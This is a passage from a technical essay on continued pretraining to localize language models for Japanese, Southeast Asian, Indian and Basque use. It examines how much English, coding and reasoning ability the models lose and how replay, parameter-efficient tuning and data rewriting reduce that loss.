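2. They ran pylint, a program that checks coding style, and kept the 24.1 million samples that scored at least 7 out of 10.
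3. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct rewrote each sample to follow Google's style guide, with clearer names, comments and structure.
4. The same model rewrote the samples again so that each would run on its own. It also replaced slow algorithms and turned trivial snippets into useful examples.

To measure each step, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code, and changed only the code between runs. The two filters together added 1 to 2 points on HumanEval, the first rewrite added 7 to 9, and the second added another 5 to 6. Training on the finished dataset gave a score 17.0 points higher than training on Stack-Edu, a public dataset made by filtering alone, and left the model better at coding than before CPT. The advantage was 10.3 points in a shorter experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, so the benefit isn't limited to Llama.

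The team built SwallowMath, its mathematics dataset, in much the same way. The model rewrote pages from FineMath-4+, a public collection of mathematical web pages, removing clutter, restoring missing context and writing out solutions step by step. Replacing the original pages with the rewritten ones raised scores by 12.4 points on GSM8K and by 7.6 on MATH, a harder test.

These results matter for premise 2 because the work required is modest and falls mostly on the first team to do it. Rewriting the code took only 22% more computation than having the same model grade it, and other teams can download the finished datasets.

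As a side effect, the first rewrite lowered scores on MBPP, another coding test, by about 10 points. Fujii and colleagues traced this to function names. Training on the rewritten code had led the model to use tidier names, while MBPP's automatic checks require specific ones. They dropped the test from their evaluation. Their explanation is convincing, but it also shows that CPT can change a model's behavior in ways that a short list of tests will miss. The dataset covers only Python, and it probably reflects Llama 3.3's programming style.

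Those preferences may have helped Llama 3.3 Swallow. The model that rewrote the code was also its base model, so the training text resembled what the base model would have written. Training on such text should change the weights less.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then recovered most of the remaining loss. The team converted its code into a million pairs of requests and answers. In 8B trials, these pairs worked less well when mixed with Japanese conversations from the start, so the team trained first on the pairs alone and then on the mixture. JHumanEval rose from 60.4 to 70.0, recovering 9.6 of the 14.0 points. The remaining gap is about seven of 164 problems, which could be due to chance. As with any retraining, the recovery doesn't show that the ability had survived CPT.

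JHumanEval is also sensitive to prompt formatting. Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.1 Swallow v0.5* (2025) notes that another Japanese model, PLaMo 2 8B, scored 21.3 when the prompt ended with a line break and 39.7 when it didn't. Part of the 14-point fall might therefore reflect the form of the prompt.

The same release gives good evidence that the training recipe matters apart from the base model. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B again on its improved data, including the rewritten code and mathematics. The new model scored 15.5 points higher on JHumanEval and 10.8 points higher on MGSM than the team's earlier version, and it did not do noticeably worse on any of the ten Japanese tests.

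### The reasoning models of 2026

In February 2026 the team released adaptations of two families of reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to Okazaki's *継続事前学習による推論型大規模言語モデルの構築* (slides on building reasoning models through CPT), 45% of the training data was Japanese web text, to teach knowledge of Japan, and 20% was English web text, to prevent forgetting. Mathematics and code made up another 20%. The remaining 15% was requests with worked reasoning and answers, included because ordinary CPT tends to turn a reasoning model back into one that doesn't reason.

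Compared with 2023, the share of Japanese had halved and the total amount of text had at least doubled. The team had also become far more selective, keeping 69 million of 11.6 billion Japanese pages, or about 0.6%.

The models went through CPT, then SFT, then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Swallow LLM's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) reports that the 120B model gained 15.0 points on AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the 20B model gained 23.3. The two years of AIME papers contain 60 problems, so these gains equal 9 and 14 problems. They provide little evidence about whether CPT harms mathematical ability, because the reinforcement learning trained that ability directly.

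The 120B model also lost 8.6 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The team hasn't found the cause but suggests that its method of always choosing the most likely next token may have contributed. On the 198-question version of GPQA that developers usually report, the drop would be 17 questions, which is close to the limit of what chance could produce. The model's score on the Japanese version rose, so it probably did not lose scientific knowledge. If the loss is real, it more likely concerns how the model handles such questions in English.

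These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because they come from the second version of the team's leaderboard. Swallow LLM has since added newer models such as Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 and stopped evaluating older series such as Gemma 2.

The team's most recent model, released in November 2026, is also outside the series. Local Model Watch's *SwaFlow-1B* (2026) describes a model with 1.59 billion weights that does not produce text one token at a time. This makes it a different kind of language model from the Swallow adaptations, so the February releases are still the latest evidence on localization.

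### Japanese first

An English deficit can also arise when a team leaves English out of chat tuning. The chat-tuned Swallow version of Gemma 2 2B scored 5.8 points lower in English than Google's, but CPT accounted for only 1.3 points of that gap. The other 4.5 arose during tuning, when Google raised English by 5.0 points and the Swallow team raised it by 0.5, because the Swallow team concentrated on Japanese conversation and used no English examples. At 9B, CPT accounts for just 0.2 of a 3.8-point gap. Swallow LLM suggests that English examples may be necessary at this stage, and adding them would be much easier than repairing damage from CPT.

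Swallow LLM's *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026) reports English averages of 69.4 for the 8B model and 73.2 for 30B-A3B, both below Alibaba's own versions. Swallow and Alibaba built their versions from the same Alibaba pretrained models, so the scores compare two ways of finishing the same model. During continued pretraining, the 8B Swallow model improved on its pretrained base in almost every test, including mathematics and coding, so forgetting what the base model knew does not explain why it scores below Alibaba's version.

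The 32B model did better than Alibaba's version on many English tests. Size can't be the whole reason, since 30B-A3B has nearly as many weights. One difference is that Alibaba never released a pretrained 32B model, so the team had to start from the finished one, which included all of Alibaba's tuning. Another is that 30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token. There isn't enough evidence in the record to separate the effects of these two differences.

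The project's goals have broadened since 2023, when the team wanted to build a strong model specialized in Japanese. Swallow LLM's *Open Japanese LLMs from academic research and development* now lists English, mathematics, coding and reasoning alongside knowledge of Japan. In its notes on Qwen3, the team says it still puts Japanese first when these goals conflict. It released the first Swallow models even though the smallest had lost 5 points in English. The team improved its data because it feared forgetting, but it still changed its models heavily.

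## Southeast Asian and Indian adaptations

Japanese is fairly easy to localize for because it has so much text that the Swallow team could discard more than 99% of the web pages it collected. Most Southeast Asian and Indian languages have far less text, and many tokenizers split their scripts into far more tokens.

As in Japan, how much English a model loses seems to depend more on how the team trains it than on which languages it learns. The losses range from almost nothing to about 40% of the base model's score. The local gains vary much more than in Japan.

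### Repeating scarce text

Sea AI Lab in Singapore adapted Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models to 13 Southeast Asian languages. After cleaning, the team had 475 billion tokens of Vietnamese text and 61 billion of Thai, but 6.5 billion of Burmese, 1.7 billion of Khmer and only 0.5 billion of Lao (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Sailor2*).

The team used about a fifth of its Vietnamese text and repeated the Burmese and Khmer text almost four times, because training on the text in its original proportions would have produced a model for Vietnamese and Indonesian. It added Lao and five other small languages only in a short final stage, at a tenth of the earlier learning rate. Lao made up about 0.33 billion of the more than 500 billion tokens.

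The team also needed a way to recognize good text in languages with few resources. It machine-translated well-regarded English datasets into each language, trained a classifier to pick out web pages that resembled the translations, and kept the top 20% for the final stage. This is a sensible way to remove junk, but it might also remove good local writing that doesn't resemble English writing. A model can then learn a language mostly from the texts closest to what its base model had already learned.

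### What Sailor2 and SEA-LION did to English

The same laboratory had studied the trade-off between English and regional languages a year earlier, while developing the first Sailor models. In *Sailor*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a small English model with 120 million weights, then continued its training on many different mixes of English and regional text. For a given amount of training, a larger share of regional text always made the model's English worse, even when the mix included good English text.

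The English error followed a curve that depended on only two settings, the share of English text $p_E$ and the learning rate $\eta$, combined as

$$\log p_E - \log \eta = \log\frac{p_E}{\eta}.$$

The error on a regional language depended on that language's share $p_R$ in a different combination:

$$\log p_R + \log \eta = \log(p_R\,\eta).$$

The two formulas suggest that, for the same protection of English, adding English text should reduce regional learning much less than lowering the learning rate. Suppose a mix is 10% English and 90% regional text. Doubling the English share and halving the learning rate both double $p_E/\eta$, so they should protect English equally well. But doubling the English share reduces $p_R\,\eta$ by only 11%, while halving the learning rate reduces it by 50%. The formulas come from small models and predict error on text, so they are only a rough guide to test scores.

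Two larger projects allow a crude check. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes version 3 of AI Singapore's models, which the team trained on 200 billion tokens (55% regional languages, 25% English and 20% code) at a peak learning rate of 0.00001. Sailor2's main stage used 450 billion tokens, of which about 11% were English and none were code, at a learning rate ten times as high. The ratio of English share to learning rate, $p_E/\eta$, was about 22 times higher for SEA-LION, so SEA-LION should have kept its English much better.

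As an extra protection, the Sailor2 team added new layers to the Qwen models before training, expanding the 7B model to 8B and the 14B model to 20B. In the technique they borrowed, each new layer at first passes its input through unchanged, so the enlarged model starts out behaving like the original. Dou and colleagues wanted the new layers to store the regional knowledge so that it would not overwrite the English and Chinese in the original layers.

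Ng and colleagues ran both families through the same six English tests. The table gives scores before and after continued pretraining (CPT).

| English test | Sailor2 8B, from Qwen2.5 7B | SEA-LION v3 9B, from Gemma 2 9B | SEA-LION v3 8B, from chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 37.4 → 25.7 | 34.5 → 32.8 | 29.4 → 27.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 35.8 → 27.6 | 34.1 → 37.2 | 26.1 → 26.0 |
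| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 10.0 → 4.9 | 10.5 → 10.3 | 10.6 → 7.5 |
| MATH (hardest level) | 18.9 → 7.0 | 13.1 → 9.9 | 17.5 → 9.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 33.7 → 22.0 | 20.4 → 30.1 | 77.0 → 16.6 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 14.1 → 19.0 | 14.3 → 14.1 | 6.8 → 12.1 |
| Average | 25.0 → 17.7 | 21.2 → 22.4 | 27.9 → 16.6 |

Sailor2 lost 7.3 points on average, or 29% of Qwen's score. It fell 11.7 points on MMLU-Pro, which has about 12,000 questions, so chance can't explain the drop. The added layers evidently didn't prevent the loss, although Dou and colleagues describe the model's English and Chinese as stable. A rival team ran these tests, so an independent rerun would be useful.

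Sailor2's developers also published results that point to a loss. On RULER, a test of how well models use long inputs, the base model Qwen2.5 7B scored 86.7 with inputs of 4,000 tokens and 78.6 with 32,000. After CPT, the 8B Sailor2 model scored 69.4 and 9.6 at the same lengths. A relatively small amount of further training, 4 billion tokens of long texts, raised these scores to 80.0 and 54.6, still below the base model's. As in Japan, the larger model kept more of its ability. The 20B model matched its base at 4,000 tokens even before this extra training, and afterwards came within 6 points of it at 32,000.

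The Gemma version of SEA-LION did much better, as the formula predicts. Its average rose by 1.3 points, entirely because it followed instructions better. The other five scores fell by an average of 0.4 points, with mathematics falling by 3.3. None of the six tests covers coding, so they don't measure the effect of the 20% share of code.

The starting point is also in some doubt. Ng and colleagues name the pretrained Gemma 2 9B as the base, but elsewhere they attribute their models' gains in following instructions to starting from chat-tuned models. If their Gemma model also started from a chat-tuned version, the right baseline is that version's score of 28.9, and the model lost 6.5 points.

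For the Llama version, changing the baseline reverses the conclusion. Ng and colleagues compare it with Meta's pretrained model, which scored 13.9, and conclude that the English text helped to limit forgetting. But they had started from the chat-tuned model, which scored 27.9. Compared with that model, their version lost 11.3 points, about nine-tenths of them in following instructions. Different prompts for chat-tuned and pretrained models might account for part of the gap, but Ng and colleagues themselves say that CPT eroded the model's ability to follow instructions.

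### Repairing SEA-LION v3

The SEA-LION team then fine-tuned its models in two rounds. The first used about 9.5 million examples, mostly English reasoning, mathematics and code. The second used 7.3 million, most of them in Southeast Asian languages. The Llama version's score for following instructions recovered to 62.9 after the first round and 78.8 after the second, slightly higher than the score of Meta's original model.

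The tuning data contains 16.8 million examples, about 50 times as many as the Thai assistant Typhoon-S used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Few national projects could write or check that many. But they don't need to write them from scratch, because the first round used public datasets, and other models generated most of the regional examples in the second.

The second round also caused some forgetting. It raised the Gemma version's regional average by 10 points, but the model's mathematics score fell from 24.2 to 20.8 and its BBH score from 38.5 to 36.1. Ng and colleagues still saw effects of forgetting, so they merged the model with earlier copies and with other companies' chat models.

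The finished Llama version averaged 30.4 in English, compared with 27.9 for Meta's chat model. Premise 1 therefore held for this model halfway through its development but not for the finished version. It is hard to tell how much of the loss the training itself repaired, because the team also merged Meta's chat model back in.

The finished Gemma version has a larger lead over Google's chat model, 35.4 to 28.9, but much of that lead probably comes from a scoring failure. Google's chat model scored 0.2 in mathematics, while the pretrained version scored 13.1. Chat tuning is unlikely to have destroyed the skill, so the scoring program probably couldn't parse the chat model's answers. The mathematics test accounts for 4.0 points of the 6.6-point lead.

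These projects don't suggest that a developer has to give up English to gain regional skill. On an early version of SEA-HELM, a suite of Southeast Asian tests, CPT raised SEA-LION's Llama and Gemma versions 6.1 and 7.2 points above the pretrained models. Sailor2 8B scored only 0.6 points above Qwen2.5 and did worse in Vietnamese. Yet it lost far more English than the Gemma version did relative to the pretrained Gemma. Qwen2.5 had less room to improve because it was already better than Llama at these languages, and Sailor2's chat version beat Qwen's in Indonesian and Thai conversation. Still, the comparison with the Gemma version counts against the claim in premise 2 that protecting English must reduce the local gain.

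### Training only the neurons for one language

Alibaba's DAMO Academy went to the opposite extreme with the third version of SeaLLMs, changing only a tiny part of the model. The first version, introduced in *SeaLLMs* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues), used ordinary CPT with an extended vocabulary. According to *SeaLLMs 3* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2024), the team changed its method because there was too little regional text and because CPT often damaged the model's English and Chinese.

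Their method relies on earlier research which found that some of a model's neurons (small groups of weights that respond together) mainly process one language. These neurons hold only about 0.1% of the weights. The team proceeded as follows:

1. It ran text in each regional language through Alibaba's Qwen2 to find the neurons for that language.
2. It found the neurons for English and Chinese in the same way and excluded them from training.
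3. It trained only the neurons for one regional language at a time, which produced a separate model for each language.
4. It merged these models into one.

The 7B model's English scores hardly changed. They fell from 81.5 to 80.9 on M3Exam, a set of real school exams, from 71.0 to 70.6 on MMLU, and from 79.6 to 78.8 on MGSM, a difference of two school mathematics problems. Its scores in regional languages rose modestly, by an average of 2.2 points on M3Exam and 1.7 on translated MMLU questions. Thai gained 5.1 points on M3Exam and Vietnamese none. This looks more like the trade-off in premise 2, because the method barely changed English scores but also improved regional ones fairly little.

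Results were similar in a later test of the chat models. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025) reports that the chat version of SeaLLMs 3 averaged 59.1 on regional exam questions, compared with 57.8 for Qwen2's own chat version.

The chat version had one larger English deficit, scoring 74.8 on the English part of MGSM while Qwen2's chat version scored 82.0. The difference is 18 problems out of 250, close to the limit of what chance could produce. The model beat Qwen2's chat version by 12.8 points in Thai and 6.8 in Vietnamese, so it hadn't become worse at arithmetic. Tuning is a more likely cause than the neuron training, which had caused a loss of only 0.8 points. Zhang and colleagues had balanced the languages in their examples after finding that too much English hurt the results. The Swallow team's chat-tuned Gemma models had a similar deficit for a similar reason.

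SeaLLMs 3 is a clear example of developers limiting language training because they feared forgetting. But its developers also added safety examples to the fine-tuning data, including culturally sensitive ones for particular countries, and did not mention any risk to English from them. This fits poorly with premise 4, that fear of forgetting limits how far developers change a model's values.

### The tokenizer trade-off

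SEA-LION v4.8, which AI Singapore released in September 2026, uses NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models and keeps their tokenizer. This tokenizer needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the one in earlier SEA-LION models. Indonesian and Vietnamese are mostly unaffected.

The inefficiency affects both training and use. During continued pre-training, AI Singapore trained v4.8 on sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. A Khmer passage that fills such a sequence would take only about 1,600 tokens with the earlier tokenizer, so at this stage the model trains on much shorter stretches of Khmer at once. A billion tokens of Khmer contain only a fifth as much text. When answering in Khmer, the model takes five times as many steps to write the same sentence.

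Adding Khmer pieces to the vocabulary is the obvious solution, but it changes the model more. Each new piece needs new input and output vectors. The base model also learned Khmer from the old fragments, so when the tokenizer splits the text differently, the layers receive unfamiliar sequences and have to relearn part of the language. The extra training increases the risk that the model will lose some of its English ability.

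In the first Sailor project, Dou and colleagues tried expanding a model's vocabulary but abandoned the approach. They added 15,000 pieces to the vocabulary of Mistral, a French company's model, and trained it on 20 billion tokens. Its score on Thai questions was still 10% below that of the unmodified model. Training the vectors for the new pieces before the rest of the model didn't solve the problem.

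Swallow had better results in Japanese, where its enlarged vocabulary did about as well as the original after 100 billion tokens. The difference is most likely due to the amount of training, though the team's starting values for the new vectors may also have helped. If the amount of training is the reason, a new vocabulary greatly reduces performance at first, but a team can recover the loss with enough text. Lao, with half a billion tokens, doesn't have enough. The languages that most need a better tokenizer therefore often have too little text to recover from adding one.

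AI Singapore kept Nemotron's tokenizer so that the trained input and output layers would still fit. It acknowledges that more training text can't fully make up for the tokenizer's inefficiency, and leaves a new vocabulary to future work.

The third option is to choose a base model that already has a suitable tokenizer. After its trials with the French Mistral and the American Llama 2, the Sailor team chose a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5, partly because its large vocabulary handled Southeast Asian languages efficiently. Ng and colleagues likewise think Gemma's larger vocabulary helped their Gemma version outperform the Llama one. The tokenizer can therefore influence which company's model a project starts from, and so which base-model defaults it might inherit.

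Tokenizers can also make a model appear to have lost a capability. One Sailor model scored 38.9 on a question-answering test, but only 18.8 when the prompt ended with an extra space. A space normally forms a single token with whatever follows it, so it rarely appeared alone in the training data. The team trained the model on another 2 billion tokens while randomly varying how the tokenizer split words, after which the extra space lowered the score by only 2.5 points. A regression test that used different spacing for the base and localized models could show a 20-point loss unrelated to the training.

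### SEA-LION v4.8

The newest SEA-LION models come in two sizes, with 30 billion and 120 billion weights. AI Singapore trained the smaller one on 150 billion tokens and the larger one on only 33.5 billion. Most of this data was questions and answers, worked reasoning, code and translated sentence pairs, with little ordinary web text. *OPENSEAL* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) had found translated pairs more effective than ordinary text for teaching a model new languages.

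The regional average rose from 46.89 to 51.57 for the 30B model and from 49.30 to 63.44 for the 120B model. The 46.89 baseline is Nemotron 3 Nano's score and differs from the 46.06 in the abstract of AI Singapore's report.

| Language | 30B, before → after | 120B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 → 10.6 | 5.0 → 31.4 |
| Tamil | 22.5 → 33.1 | 21.8 → 56.4 |
| Filipino | 55.5 → 61.8 | 66.9 → 71.0 |
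| Malay | 58.0 → 62.1 | 68.7 → 73.3 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 → 64.9 | 55.3 → 70.4 |
| Thai | 62.9 → 62.6 | 56.6 → 68.7 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 → 65.9 | 70.8 → 73.1 |

The larger model gained three times as much from less than a quarter of the text. It was also trained at a lower learning rate, so CPT changed its weights about 13 times less, as roughly measured by learning rate multiplied by tokens. Large models may need less training to pick up a language. But the larger model also received more tuning afterwards, and before localization it scored worse in Thai and Vietnamese than the model a quarter of its size. This suggests that something other than knowledge of the language, such as the format of its answers, lowered its initial scores.

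The 30B model improved overall, but its general knowledge scores fell from 57.7 to 53.8 in Thai, from 63.3 to 55.5 in Vietnamese and from 61.6 to 53.3 in Malay. They rose in Indonesian and Filipino. These changes don't match the languages' shares of the training data, since Vietnamese and Malay were among the most heavily weighted languages and Filipino had no text of its own in CPT. The merge or the later tuning may have mattered more. The 120B model's knowledge scores rose in every language tested.

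These losses are in the languages the project was meant to improve, so the usual account of forgetting, in which new languages displace English, doesn't explain them. A model can apparently get better at following instructions in Vietnamese or Malay while recalling fewer facts in that language. Without English scores, it is unknown whether v4.8 also lost any ability in English, mathematics or coding.

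### Tamil, Hindi and Urdu

Tamil is mainly an Indian language, so the SEA-LION results are also relevant to India. They show how much Tamil performance depends on the base model. In the version 3 tests, Google's chat-tuned Gemma 2 scored 52.3 on Tamil language tasks and Meta's chat-tuned Llama 3.1 scored 15.4. After 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining, two rounds of tuning and several merges, the Llama version of SEA-LION scored 43.6, still below the unlocalized Gemma 2.

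In version 4.8, the 30B model's score for understanding Tamil rose from 19.4 to 75.3, but its score for reasoning in Tamil fell from 14.5 to 8.8. A model that had really learned the language would be expected to improve at both. The higher understanding score may largely reflect that the model learned to answer in the format the test requires.

Hindi adaptations of foreign models include OpenHathi, Airavata, Llama-3-Nanda and a Hindi version of NVIDIA's Nemotron. However, Hindi is no longer a very demanding test of localization, because Meta's Llama 3.1 already supports it. Urdu is a more informative test because, although it is close to Hindi, it uses the Perso-Arabic script and Llama 3.1 does not officially support it.

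Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, added Urdu, Swahili and Galician to Llama 3.1 8B in separate runs, using about 1.2 billion tokens for each language and no replay. Training all the weights made the model forget more of its existing languages than any other method they tried. This happened whether or not the new language resembled one the model already knew, so Urdu's similarity to Hindi did not prevent it.

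Owodunni and Kumar's experiment used less than 1% as much text as SEA-LION v3, so even a small localization can noticeably damage a model's old skills if nothing in the training mix preserves them. They left out replay because companies rarely publish their original training data and repeating text in dozens of supported languages would be expensive. Their experiment is therefore harsher than most national projects, which can use public English text in place of the original data, as Sailor2 and SEA-LION did.

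Training small added matrices in only the first ten and last two layers, along with the input and output vectors, reduced the forgetting. The middle layers stayed fixed. Earlier research suggests that such models do much of their reasoning there, in something close to English. English then declined least among the languages the model already knew. Models trained this way also learned Urdu, Swahili and Galician competitively, although full CPT taught the new language better. The tests covered language understanding, school mathematics and general knowledge, but not coding, the skill that the Swallow team found hardest to keep.

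## Replay and parameter-efficient tuning

Owodunni and Kumar trained without replay, but most developers do something to protect the model's existing capabilities. They replay text like the model's original training data, or they use parameter-efficient tuning, which freezes most of the model's weights and trains a small number of others. Premise 2, that developers cannot avoid the damage cheaply, depends largely on what these methods cost.

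### The cost of replay

With replay, training minimizes a weighted sum of two errors:

$$L(\theta) = (1-r)\,L_{\text{local}}(\theta) + r\,L_{\text{replay}}(\theta).$$

Here $r$ is the replay share, the fraction of all training tokens that is replayed text.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 billion tokens of local text and chooses $r = 0.2$. It needs $100/(1-0.2) = 125$ billion tokens in total, 25 billion of them replayed, so training takes 25% more computation. At $r = 0.1$, the share of English in the first Swallow models, training takes 11% more, and at $r = 0.5$ it takes twice as much. If the laboratory has only enough computation for 100 billion tokens, then at $r = 0.2$ it can train on only 80 billion tokens of local text.

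Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, measured how much replay reduces local learning. They trained several models on German, varying the share of replay but keeping the total at about 12 billion tokens per model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B lost an average of 10.8 points across tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual skill without replay, but only 3.9 with 32% replay. Replay raised its error on unseen German text by less than 1%, from 1.793 to 1.807. With replay, the 35B model lost 4.4 points instead of 9.1 and predicted German slightly better.

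Replay probably did so little harm to German learning because the German corpus held only about 5 billion tokens. The models were trained on it more than twice over without replay and about 1.6 times with 32% replay, so the replayed text mostly replaced repeated German text. Replay would reduce local-language learning more for a laboratory with plenty of fresh local text. It should do the least harm for languages with little text, whose developers have to repeat it anyway. The models were also already fairly good at German, and the team ran each experiment only once.

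Replay does not hold all the weights equally still. If the replayed text comes from the base model's own training data, the base already predicts it about as well as it can, so replay has almost no effect at first. Once training has moved the weights by an amount $\Delta$, Thede and colleagues show that the error on the old text has grown by roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F\,\Delta,$$

where $F$ measures how strongly the model's predictions on that text depend on its weights. Replay therefore acts like a set of springs, stiff for the changes that would hurt old skills and slack for the rest.

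The team's own method adjusts the amount of replay to how much German the model has left to learn and how much old material it has forgotten. At each step it draws twice as many passages as it needs, half German and half old. It scores each German passage by how much worse the model predicts it than a German specialist model does, and each old passage by how much worse the model predicts it than the base model did. It then trains on the higher-scoring half. Replay starts at zero and rises to between 19% and 32% of the batch by the end of training. Scoring adds roughly two-thirds to the computation, based on the usual estimate that running the model on a passage takes a third of the computation of training on it. The method also requires training the German specialist first.

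With this method, a laboratory doesn't have to guess $r$, but a fixed share can work about as well. For the 35B model, 32% replay gave nearly the same results as a selection made by a much smaller model, both in German and on the old skills.

### The Basque experiment

English text can also help a model learn the local language. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained one version of Llama 2 7B only on a Basque corpus of 4.7 billion tokens, and another on a mix of Basque and 20% English. Both versions were trained for 10,000 steps, or about 10 billion tokens, so the mixed version was trained on less Basque.

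The table includes several variants the team tried later. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 3.5 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among 3.5 equally likely tokens. The Basque tasks are multiple-choice questions on trivia, language, exams and reading, with worked examples in the prompt. The pattern test contains no language, and its prompts show short lists of numbers or letters, each followed by one item from the list, such as the largest number. The model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new list.

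| Training of Llama 2 7B | Basque perplexity | Basque tasks | Pattern test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64 | 27.4 | 44.7 |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9 | 20.1 |
| Basque with 20% English | 3.35 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| English in the first tenth of training only | 3.08 | 35.1 | 42.9 |
| Basque only, with weight averaging | 2.98 | 34.9 | 42.7 |
| Basque only, learning rate cut tenfold | 8.29 | 27.4 | 29.4 |
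| Basque only, with LoRA | 3.68 | 28.0 | 39.6 |

The two main versions predicted Basque text almost equally well throughout training, as measured by perplexity. But the Basque-only version hardly improved on the Basque tasks, while the mixed version gained almost 7 points. The Basque-only version also lost most of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. It scored 20 on the pattern test, where picking an item from each list at random would score about 31, so it often failed even to answer with an item from the list. The test has 1,050 questions, so the low score is unlikely to be due to chance.

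The Basque-only version's pattern score fell almost to zero in the first few steps, then recovered slowly and only partly. The mixed version's score declined mildly over the first 2,000 steps and then held steady. The two versions' scores on the Basque tasks didn't clearly differ until around step 3,000. A team that watched only perplexity and task scores would have noticed the damage long after it happened.

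Elhady and colleagues propose that the start of training is a critical period. They think the sudden switch to a new language moves the weights far and fast, and the model loses its ability to use examples before it has learned enough Basque to benefit from them. The Basque-only version's weights had moved seven times as far as the mixed version's by step 100, and 15 times as far by step 1,000. The researchers also report that the Basque-only weights moved further in the first ten steps than the mixed version's did in the whole run. That is surprising because the learning rate was still warming up from near zero, so the test scores are safer evidence than the distances.

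The best support for a critical period is that the version trained with English in just the first 1,000 steps did as well as the version trained with English throughout. If English made up 20% of the text in those steps, it was about 2% of all the training text, and the extra computation would be negligible.

The effect of replaying English depends on how well the base model already handles the target language. Llama 3.1 8B, which predicted Basque well from the start, scored 55.8 on the Basque tasks with English and 54.8 without, and its pattern score hardly changed either way. This may also explain why the adaptive method can begin with no replay, since its models could already handle German. With Llama 2 and Arabic or Indonesian, English helped but didn't prevent the damage. Even with 20% English, the pattern score fell from 44.7 to 32.6 after Arabic training and to 30.8 after Indonesian.

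The experiment did not test English, so it can't show how much English each version kept. The team also didn't briefly retrain the damaged model to see whether the lost ability was still in the weights. But the experiment does count against a common form of premise 2, which holds that every token of English used in training makes the model worse at the local language.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar benefit outside language adaptation. Mixing general web text into the training was like having 1.87 times as much new data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. Code gained least and has the least in common with web text. Basque does not fit that pattern, since it gained a lot from English despite being unrelated to it.

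### What to replay when the original data is secret

When a model's original training data is secret, developers usually substitute public text of the same general kind. *EstLLM* (2026) describes an Estonian adaptation that used public collections of English, Python code and mathematics. The main Estonian corpus supplied only 8.6 billion of the 35.7 billion tokens. The team also began with a short warm-up phase on its best text, including translated sentence pairs, to make the change of language less abrupt. This is consistent with the idea of a critical period.

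Replay can also work with substitute data, though less precisely than with the original data. Thede and colleagues replayed NVIDIA's published training data for both NVIDIA's Nemotron and Qwen3.5, whose training data is secret. The Qwen models started with a higher error on this text, so they could lower it partly by learning the text rather than by keeping what they already knew. With the adaptive method, the error on the replayed text barely rose, but the 9B model still lost about 6 points in reasoning and mathematics, compared with about 10 without replay. Fixed replay protected those skills better. A low error on substitute text is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its skills.

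The breadth of the replayed text matters as well as its amount. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) tested this on invented biographies and found that, with about the same number of replay tokens, covering more people led to less forgetting than covering half as many people twice. A replay sample of practical size can't cover everything a large model knows, which may be why the 7B Swallow model lost so much general knowledge but could still read English passages well.

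A model can also write its own replay text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, gave Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, a chat-tuned model, nothing but the marker that opens a text. It produced passages that resembled its pretraining data, such as the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. The team then trained the model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To preserve the old skills, it added a penalty for changed predictions:

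$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\theta}\right).$$

The second term measures how far the new model's next-token probabilities differ from the base model's on the replayed text, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Adding this penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge, whether the replayed text was self-written or public. Ordinary next-word training on the public text made forgetting worse than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn a second new kind of text. This may be specific to the small model or the setup, since ordinary training on substitute text clearly helped the larger Qwen models. The penalty takes more computation than ordinary replay because the base model also has to process the replayed text, and the developer has to generate that text too.

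Marek and colleagues also found a case where replay could not prevent the loss. They trained very small models on English and then on Spanish. A model that had been trained on 20 tokens of text per weight learned Spanish without losing English. Another had been trained on 17,000 tokens per weight and was close to the limit of what it could store, so it lost some English whenever it gained Spanish. Developers now often train small models for a very long time because they are cheap to run. If the result holds for models of practical size, it could help explain why the smaller Swallow models lost more English. Premise 2 would then be strongest for countries that can only afford small models.

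### Lowering the learning rate

Marek and colleagues confirmed that a lower learning rate, which needs no extra data, reduces forgetting. But halving the rate roughly doubles the training steps and computation needed to reach the same level in the new language, and the benefit shrinks as the rate falls. With replay, their models could train quickly at a high rate and still forget little.

The result was worse for Basque. When the learning rate was cut tenfold, most of the damage remained and the model learned much less Basque, with a perplexity of 8.29. This may be because there were too few training steps for such a low rate.

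The weight-averaging result in the table is hard to reconcile with this. After every step, Elhady and colleagues set the weights to 92% of their previous value plus 8% of their new one, so the model keeps 8% of each update. That amounts to dividing the learning rate by 12.5. Yet averaging worked very well, while the tenfold cut in learning rate failed. The learning-rate trials were preliminary and may have differed in some other way, so neither result is safe to rely on until another team repeats both.

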